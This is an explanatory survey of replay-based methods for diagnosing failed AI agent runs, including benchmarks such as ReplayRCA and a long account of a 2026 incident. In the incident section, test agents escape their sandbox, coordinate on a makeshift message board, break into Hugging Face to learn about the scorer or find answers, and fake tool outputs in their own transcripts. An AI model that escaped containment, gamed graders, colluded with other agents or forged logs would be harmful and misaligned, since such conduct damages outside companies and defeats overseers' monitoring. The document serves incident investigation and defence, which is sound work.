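
1. Restore the environment and the model's messages to their state just before step t.
2. Execute a replacement action in place of the original, and give the model the result.
3. Let the same model continue with the same settings until it stops, then check the outcome.
4. Repeat this several times.
5. Do the same with the agent's original action at step t, as a placebo continuation.

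Canale and Soulis call the difference between the two success rates causal repair. If a_t is the original action, a′ is the replacement and each is followed by k continuations, the formula is

repair(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ_j Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ_j Y_j(t, a_t)

where Y_j is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Suppose the investigator replaces `make diagnose` with a command that reads the configuration file. A continuation counts as successful if it repairs the tests without publishing a key. Three of five continuations succeed after the change (60%) and one of five after the placebo (20%), so the causal repair is +40 percentage points.

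One such result is weak evidence. If the change had no effect and four of the ten continuations were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would put at least three of those four in the changed group 26% of the time. A benchmark can average over many failures, but someone investigating a single incident needs to run more continuations.

Without the placebo, the investigator would credit the new command with the full 60%, including runs that would have recovered after the original command. The error grows when a method tries several replacements and keeps the best, as it does when a developer reruns a task until it passes. *CausalFlow* (2026), for example, counts a step as responsible if any proposed replacement for it leads to success.

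Even with the placebo as a baseline, causal repair depends on both how bad the original action was and how good the replacement is. Suppose the original command at step 4 gives a 20% chance of success, the replacement gives 60%, and letting the model choose the step again gives 30%. Only 10 of the 40 percentage points of repair come from the original command being worse than the model's usual choice, and the other 30 come from the replacement being better than that choice. A large repair therefore shows that the step was a good place to intervene, but the agent may not have made an unusual mistake there. Adding a third group of continuations, in which the model chooses the step again, separates the two amounts.

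Replacing `make diagnose` removes both the script's effects and its output. To test more specifically whether the leak depended on the model seeing the key, the investigator could run the script but delete the key from its output.

### What ReplayRCA found

ReplayRCA tests whether one model can repair another model's failed run with a single action. The runs are in OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents called workers issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The environment is deterministic, and a program checks that the final state is exactly right, with refunds correct to the cent.

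The benchmark gives a diagnosing model the whole run and tells it that the run failed, but not why. The model picks one step and proposes one action to replace it. The benchmark deletes or shortens free text in the replacement so that the diagnosing model cannot use it to pass instructions to the worker. Before applying the change, the benchmark re-executes the recorded actions and requires every result to match the record byte for byte. The original worker then continues the run five times after the replacement and five times after the placebo.

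Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. Raising it for Haiku added 15.2 points, enough to move it from last place to fourth.

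Individual diagnoses were less stable than average scores. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures again, its average score changed by 3.5 points, but it chose the same step in 74% of cases. The repair score for a given failure changed by 21 points on average. An investigator who asks a model for one diagnosis should therefore test other steps as well as the one it names.

The results for one 44-step run show how much the exact change matters. The worker had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but failed because its email was missing or incomplete.

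| Replacement | Models that chose it | Success after the change | Success after the placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Send a different email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Change the refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

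The change at step 42 replaced a refund of €2.66 with one of €12.26, and every continuation then failed. In the placebo, which kept the original refund, three of five continuations succeeded. Without a placebo at that step, there would have been no sign that the change did harm, because the original run had also failed. A placebo from another step would give the wrong comparison, since the worker's chance of recovery varied along the run.

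### Forcing a change at the last step

Canale and Soulis also made GPT-6.1 Sol intervene at the last step of every run. Its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1, a loss of 17.1 points (95% interval 6 to 28). They conclude that the last-step shortcut does not carry over to a benchmark scored by replay.

That is right about the size of the advantage, but the forced interventions still repaired more than a quarter of the failures. The model could use the whole log and choose any replacement, whereas Naagarajan and Streif's rule only picks a step, without using the log. The last step is also sometimes the right place to intervene. When models chose it themselves, 90% of the continuations succeeded, mostly because the worker had stopped with one thing left to do. The experiment shows that a fixed position is a poor choice for this model on these failures, but it doesn't show how other models would perform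 under the same restriction.

Scoring the models by agreement instead of causal repair would also have changed their ranking. GPT-6 Astra had the highest agreement, choosing the step that the other models preferred in 87% of cases, but it came eighth on causal repair. Grok came first on causal repair and third on agreement.

### Which failures entered the test

The 62 failures are only some of what went wrong in OpsWorld. Of the workers' 792 first attempts, 124 ended in a clean failure, where the worker finished without hitting a technical error or its step limit. Canale and Soulis ran these tasks twice more and kept the 78 cases where the worker failed at least two of its three attempts. They then restarted each run at its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and replayed the original action. They kept a failure only if at most one of five continuations succeeded.

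This filter suits the benchmark, because a failure that usually disappears on restart leaves little room for a repair to improve the success rate. If 70% of placebo continuations succeed, even a perfect correction can score only +30 points. But the filter also means that the +51.3 points apply only to persistent failures. Many failures in ordinary use are less stable, as Luan and colleagues found in their reruns. Most of the sample also comes from one worker, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which produced 41 of the 62 runs.

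The filter is also imprecise. A failure with a true recovery rate of 30% would pass the five-continuation check 53% of the time. A run that rarely recovers from one step may also recover more often from another. The retained failures recovered in 3.5% of continuations from the first irreversible action, but in 27.7% when the benchmark replayed the original action at a random step. A likely reason is that random steps often come earlier, before the worker has read or missed the information behind its mistake. The paired placebo corrects the scores for this difference because it always starts at the diagnosed step.

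Stronger workers produced few failures that could pass the filter. Qwen 3.8 Flash made 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks, and only three of its failures were systematic. All three runs recovered in at least 60% of continuations, so Canale and Soulis could not use any of them. The method may therefore need many runs to find a usable failure in capable agents whose remaining failures are mostly intermittent.

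### Intervening before the outcome is known

The main test gives the diagnosing model an advantage by revealing that the run failed. Canale and Soulis removed this advantage in a second test, where five supervising models followed recorded runs and could replace one irreversible action without seeing what came next. The runs included 25 successes as well as the 62 failures, and each intervention carried a 5-point penalty to discourage needless ones.

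GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs gained 45.2 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards, but only 30.6 when it supervised runs live, before subtracting the penalty for interruptions. The other three models that took both tests showed no statistically significant difference between them. As a supervisor, Sol tended to intervene early and make the worker read another document or order, which left the later decision to the worker. This suggests that a model's diagnoses of finished runs may be a poor basis for choosing it as a live monitor, though the evidence comes from one model in one simulated environment.

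### Other ways to change a run

DoVer divides a failed run into separate attempts and proposes a cause of failure for each. It then edits either the coordinating agent's plan or its instruction to another agent, restores a saved checkpoint, and runs the edited version three times. With the multi-agent system Magentic-One, 17.6% of these runs succeeded on the two Who&When task sets and 27.5% on a set of easier research questions. With a different system, 49.0% succeeded on mathematics problems.

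DoVer also records whether the agents carried out the edit. In one case, the coordinator told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. The run failed again, but this was weak evidence about the proposed cause because the agent had not carried out the edit. Across the three research sets, DoVer classed 29% to 67% of its tests as inconclusive and 14% to 24% of the hypotheses as refuted. A refutation applies only to the particular edit, since a better edit at the same step might have worked.

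The paper compares DoVer with two methods that ask the model to criticise its final answer, neither of which repaired any of 26 failures. It does not compare DoVer with rerunning from the same checkpoints without changing anything, so some of the runs DoVer repaired might have succeeded on a second try anyway.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the same model choose a step again instead of supplying a correction. The method keeps the earlier actions fixed, runs the agent forward from that step many times and measures the change in the probability of a bad outcome. However, rerunning from an early step also lets the model change every later step. Suppose a run has three steps and fails only if the second goes wrong, which happens half the time. Rerunning failed runs from step 1 or step 2 would prevent half the failures, even though step 1 is harmless, while rerunning from step 3 would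 prevent none. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step with a statistically detectable effect, which is step 2 in this example.

This rule found the right step in a synthetic model with a known cause. Shah validated the method only on synthetic models, so it is unclear how well the rule would locate causes in real agent runs. The step it selects can also depend on the number of continuations, because more data may reveal a small effect at a later step.

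Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, creates errors instead of repairing them. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it replays the beginning of a run exactly, injects one error, and labels the run with that error's location. This produced 12,326 labels without annotators having to guess where a failure began. The models under test still read the finished log. Injected errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make themselves.

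| Method | What it restores | What it changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoVer | A saved checkpoint of the multi-agent system | The coordinator's plan or instruction | Success and progress over three runs |
| Causal Agent Replay | The recorded history before a step | The model chooses the step again | Change in the probability of a bad outcome |
| Who&When Pro | The start of a run, with stored tool results | Adds one error | Whether a model can find the error in the log |
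| ReplayRCA | The environment, by re-executing recorded actions | One action | Success rate minus the placebo's |

### Whether the restored runs are good enough

Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticise the existing methods, including the first three in the table, for not reporting a measured rate of how often restored runs agree with a reference, called a replay certificate. Shah recommends reporting how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions but gives no figure. Who&When Pro stops if the replay raises an exception, but this check would miss a wrong state that causes no error.

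ReplayRCA comes closer to what Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for than the methods they discuss. It compares every restored result with the original live run, and it rebuilds the state by executing the recorded steps, the approach that worked in their tests. OpsWorld keeps its state in a plain data structure and has no random tool failures, so hidden differences have fewer places to arise.

It still does not meet the full standard. Canale and Soulis describe a check that each restoration must pass, but they do not report an agreement rate or how many restorations failed. The check also covers only the actions the original worker took. A replacement action could depend on something that none of the recorded results showed, as happened with the cancelled login tokens in AppWorld. Running a fixed set of different actions from both the restored state and a reference state would test for this.

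The placebo cannot reveal defects in the restored environment, because both groups of continuations would share them. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the effect of the replacement only in that environment. Applying the result to the original run requires separate evidence that the restored and original environments behave alike.

### Why several steps can each repair the same failure

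Many failures happen only when several things go wrong in sequence. The coding agent leaked the key because the script printed it at step 4, the model copied it into the report at step 7 and the agent posted the report publicly at step 8. Changing any one of these steps would have prevented the leak, so a replay that prevents it by changing step 4 doesn't show that the other steps were harmless.

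Canale and Soulis give the example of a worker that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy could repair the run, and so could changing the amount. If the refund was too large and the worker cannot take it back, different definitions of the decisive step would give these answers:

| Definition | Step |
|---|---|
| Who&When: the earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed | 5, if reading the policy leads to the right refund |
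| Shen and colleagues: the largest drop in the chance of success | 5 or 40, depending on how often the worker would otherwise have corrected itself |
| Shah: the latest step where choosing again helps | 40, if the worker sometimes chooses the right amount |
| Naagarajan and Streif: the earliest change that makes the right final state unreachable | 40 |
| Canale and Soulis: any step where one replacement raises the success rate | Both |

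*SearchAuditor* (2026), which labels failures of agents that search for information, marks the step where the agent started down the wrong path, "not the last chance to fix it". That step helps explain why the agent went astray, though the last chance is more useful for deciding where to put a safeguard. Two studies can therefore name different steps in the same run without disagreeing about what happened.

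When two steps must both go wrong, Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over the possible combinations. One of the synthetic tests has two such steps. Its published totals imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses it again. The probability of failure is then:

- 100% if both steps keep their original, faulty actions
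- 30% if one keeps its faulty action and the model chooses the other again
- 9% if the model chooses both again

Keeping the first faulty action raises the probability of failure by 21 points when the second step is free to vary, and by 70 points when the second step is also held at its faulty action. The first step's share is the average of the two, 45.5 points. The second step gets the same share by symmetry, so together they account for the full 91-point difference. Testing each step while holding the other at its faulty action would give 70 points each, a total of 140, which counts part of the effect twice. Shah's program estimated shares of 44 and 45 points, close to the exact value of 45.5.

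The opposite problem arises when a run contains several independent mistakes, each enough to make it fail. Correcting one leaves the others to cause the failure, so every single-step test can come back negative even though all the mistakes matter. ReplayRCA's results fit this pattern. Failures that combined a missing refund with a missing or incomplete email had an average repair of +73.5 points, probably because one correction could lead the worker to handle both properly. The 13 failures that broke the checker's rules in three or more ways averaged only +13.4. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation. For runs like these, the investigator would have to correct two or more steps together before ruling any of them out.

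## What records of real incidents allow investigators to replay

Canale and Soulis could rebuild their simulated shop as often as they liked. An investigator can't rebuild another company's servers at will after a break-in, and repeating the recorded actions could repeat the damage. One of the best-documented incidents of 2026 left a very large record, but neither OpenAI's report on it nor the independent report describes a replay of any agent's run.

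### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. Some agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not at first know which model was behind them.

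OpenAI describes the incident in *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR, which evaluates AI systems, gives an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had turned an internal server for software packages into a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

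| | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Main records | System logs, security alerts, files the agents had stored outside the company, recorded runs | 1.2 million entries from the message board, about 1,300 transcripts that include the models' reasoning |
| How it established the sequence | Compared its findings with Hugging Face's and built a timeline | Traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and estimated missing times |
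| What it ran again | Software flaws, and new runs on the same benchmark | No agent runs |

OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in by comparing records. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. These records are better evidence of whose agents were responsible than a replay would be, because the two companies had kept them independently.

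METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times and checked its method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. To see how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

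People could not have read all this material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the reading, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. One agent overlooked much of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed no deliberate deception but is not confident that it would have noticed it.

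### What OpenAI ran again

OpenAI worked with the maker of the package server to reproduce the flaws the agents had found in it and to test the fixes. This confirms the flaws were real but doesn't explain why the agents looked for them.

OpenAI also gave some of the recorded runs to its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they execute. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Like an action replay, though, this test can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, so some agents would probably have tried another way. The report doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

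The closest thing to a full rerun is an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model tries to compromise outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its baseline when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI doesn't publish the baseline rate or the number of runs, or say whether the agents could find one another, as they did in July.

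### A disagreement that replay could help settle

The published accounts differ on the agents' goal. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that most agents' goal was to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

METR's conclusion rests partly on 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An analysis agent found that 97 of them showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or transcripts the main motive for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and considers the two motives hard to separate.

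The agents had already worked out how to generate their flags, but they held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's set-up had no such check.

Investigators could use prefix replay to test METR's explanation by correcting this mistake. They would restart some agents from the step before they joined the attack and tell half of them, truthfully, that the scorer ignores transcripts. The rest would continue from their original messages as a control. If the informed agents mostly submitted their flags and stopped while the others attacked, the wish to fool the scorer was probably the main cause. If both groups attacked equally often, METR's explanation would look weaker.

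Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test, because about 95% of the agents used an internal research model that METR could not query. OpenAI has encrypted that model and withdrawn it from its own researchers too, but it kept the weights, so the runs could still be replayed later. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but it accounted for only 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in METR's main set, and the causes of the two models' behavior may have differed.

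The Decoder (2026) reports that METR wants independent investigations to examine whether an agent would have done something worse under other circumstances. Answering this question also requires live runs, and METR excluded it from its investigation.

### One incident, many agents

During the incident, some agents accepted near-certain failure on their own tasks to collect information for the others, behaviour that the studies of single agents and small teams could not have revealed. The incident also had real consequences, as the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, among other data.

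As evidence of how often such an attack would happen, the incident is closer to a single run than to hundreds of independent trials. More than 90% of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began soon joined, but they had read the same messages, and some took assignments from one another. If the first few agents had found nothing at Hugging Face, perhaps none of the others would have gone there.

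It also had no control group. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. This suggests that impossible tasks made agents more likely to cheat. However, agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board, and an agent with an impossible task has more reason to keep working. A controlled rerun could separate the effect of impossible tasks from that of longer working time by giving agents solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same budget.

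Outside researchers can't do much of this analysis themselves. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 short excerpts of the models' original reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase the rest.

### Obstacles to replaying the attack

Much of the original environment no longer exists. OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems and removed the package server from its research environment, and Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials. Replaying the recorded actions against the real services would mostly fail at login, and any step that still worked would be another attack on a real company.

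An investigator would therefore need a stand-in for every outside service. The transcripts could supply the stand-ins' responses only until a live model sent a request that was not in them.

The number of agents matters less for recorded-answer replay. Messages from the board reached each agent as tool results, so an agent's transcript should contain the messages it read, and investigators can replay that agent without running the other 1,199. In a prefix replay, though, the agent might post a question that nobody in the record answered. Running all the agents live would solve this, but small differences in timing could then change which agents read which messages.

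Some steps are also missing from the transcripts. When an agent's container reset, the agent returned to an earlier point in its memory and its transcript lost the recent activity, but its messages stayed on the board. The agent could then read a message it had written but that its transcript no longer showed it writing. A replay from that transcript would lack the action that produced the message.

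### NovaFabric's replay modes

Huo and colleagues found that current test frameworks give developers little help with replaying or even logging the random parts of an agent's run. Seyedkazemi Ardebili developed NovaFabric, an open-source recorder, to fill this gap. His October 2026 report describes the design but presents no new experiments, so the claims below are the developer's own.

NovaFabric records the model and tool calls during a run. When the run ends, it searches the recorded files for secrets, removes those it finds, and lists a fingerprint of every file. The operator can then seal the recording by signing this list, and can add a timestamp from an outside service. If anyone changes a file after that, it will no longer match its fingerprint in the signed list.

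The system has five replay modes, and the report specifies what each one does.

| Mode | Runs the program again? | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic | No | Read-only inspection of any recording | Works today |
| Semantic | No | A score for the similarity of recorded responses | Works today |
| Exact | No | A check that the recording fixes the software environment and has a seed for every call | Works today |
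| Mocked | Yes | A rerun of the recorded command with stored model and tool answers | Works today |
| Intervention | Yes | A rerun with some model answers replaced; replaced tool results change only the new recording | Experimental |

The names are easy to misread. "Exact" does not replay anything, and "semantic" compares wording rather than meaning. "Mocked" means recorded-answer replay. None of the five is described as continuing a run with a live model from a chosen step, which the test of the agents' motives would require.

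The mocked mode stops with an error if a request has no stored answer or if a stored answer goes unused. A tool call without a stored answer runs live only if the operator has allowed that class of action, such as reading data or changing something outside the machine. A permissive setting lets the replay continue after a mismatch, and some model requests may then go to the real provider.

These safeguards are not enough for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them. The investigator has to block them separately.

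### Removed secrets, lost records and altered logs

Removing secrets makes a log safer to keep but harder to replay. Suppose a recorder replaces the key that the coding agent leaked with "[removed]". A replay tool that matches requests by fingerprint then won't find the stored answer unless it makes the same replacement in new requests. NovaFabric does this for calls made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting tools to models.

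If the recorder has replaced a key with a label, a live tool that needs the key can't log in during the replay. If every secret gets the same label, the investigator also can't tell which of two accounts' keys leaked. Giving each secret its own dummy value would preserve that distinction.

NovaFabric's scanner recognises only known patterns, and its developer says it misses passwords, many access tokens and several cloud companies' key formats. Recordings may therefore retain the kind of credentials that the agents stole. For some tool results, however, NovaFabric keeps only a fingerprint at the default recording level. An investigator can check a suspected value against the fingerprint, but the replay cannot supply the original result to the program.

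Records can also disappear before anyone knows they matter. On July 6, OpenAI replaced its package server after an outage. The leaders of its incident response did not yet know about the message board, and the new server had none of the earlier messages. OpenAI kept the old server's storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before the change. NovaFabric lets an operator place a legal hold, which stops routine deletion and the erasure of personal data. A hold protects only records that still exist, so a company has to keep recordings long enough for someone to notice a problem.

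Deliberate changes are harder to handle. METR found faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but that command never ran, and the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

Recorded-answer replay would return "SPOOFTEST" and report a perfect match, while action replay in a clean environment would print "REAL" and expose the fake. But if the agent had forged the output that the visible command normally prints, action replay would match too, and the investigator would have to find some effect of the hidden command, such as a changed file. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, though it could have missed better forgeries.

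OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This appears to conflict with METR's finding of faked outputs in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Neither report resolves the discrepancy. OpenAI may mean different logs, or only attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which METR also never saw succeed.

A seal would not have caught these fakes, because it shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it. The agents had interfered with the software that ran their commands, so the output was false before it reached the log. NovaFabric would have recorded "SPOOFTEST", sealed it and later verified it as intact. An independent record is a better check. If Hugging Face's server logged a download by an agent when the agent's transcript shows a harmless command, the investigator has reason to doubt the transcript.
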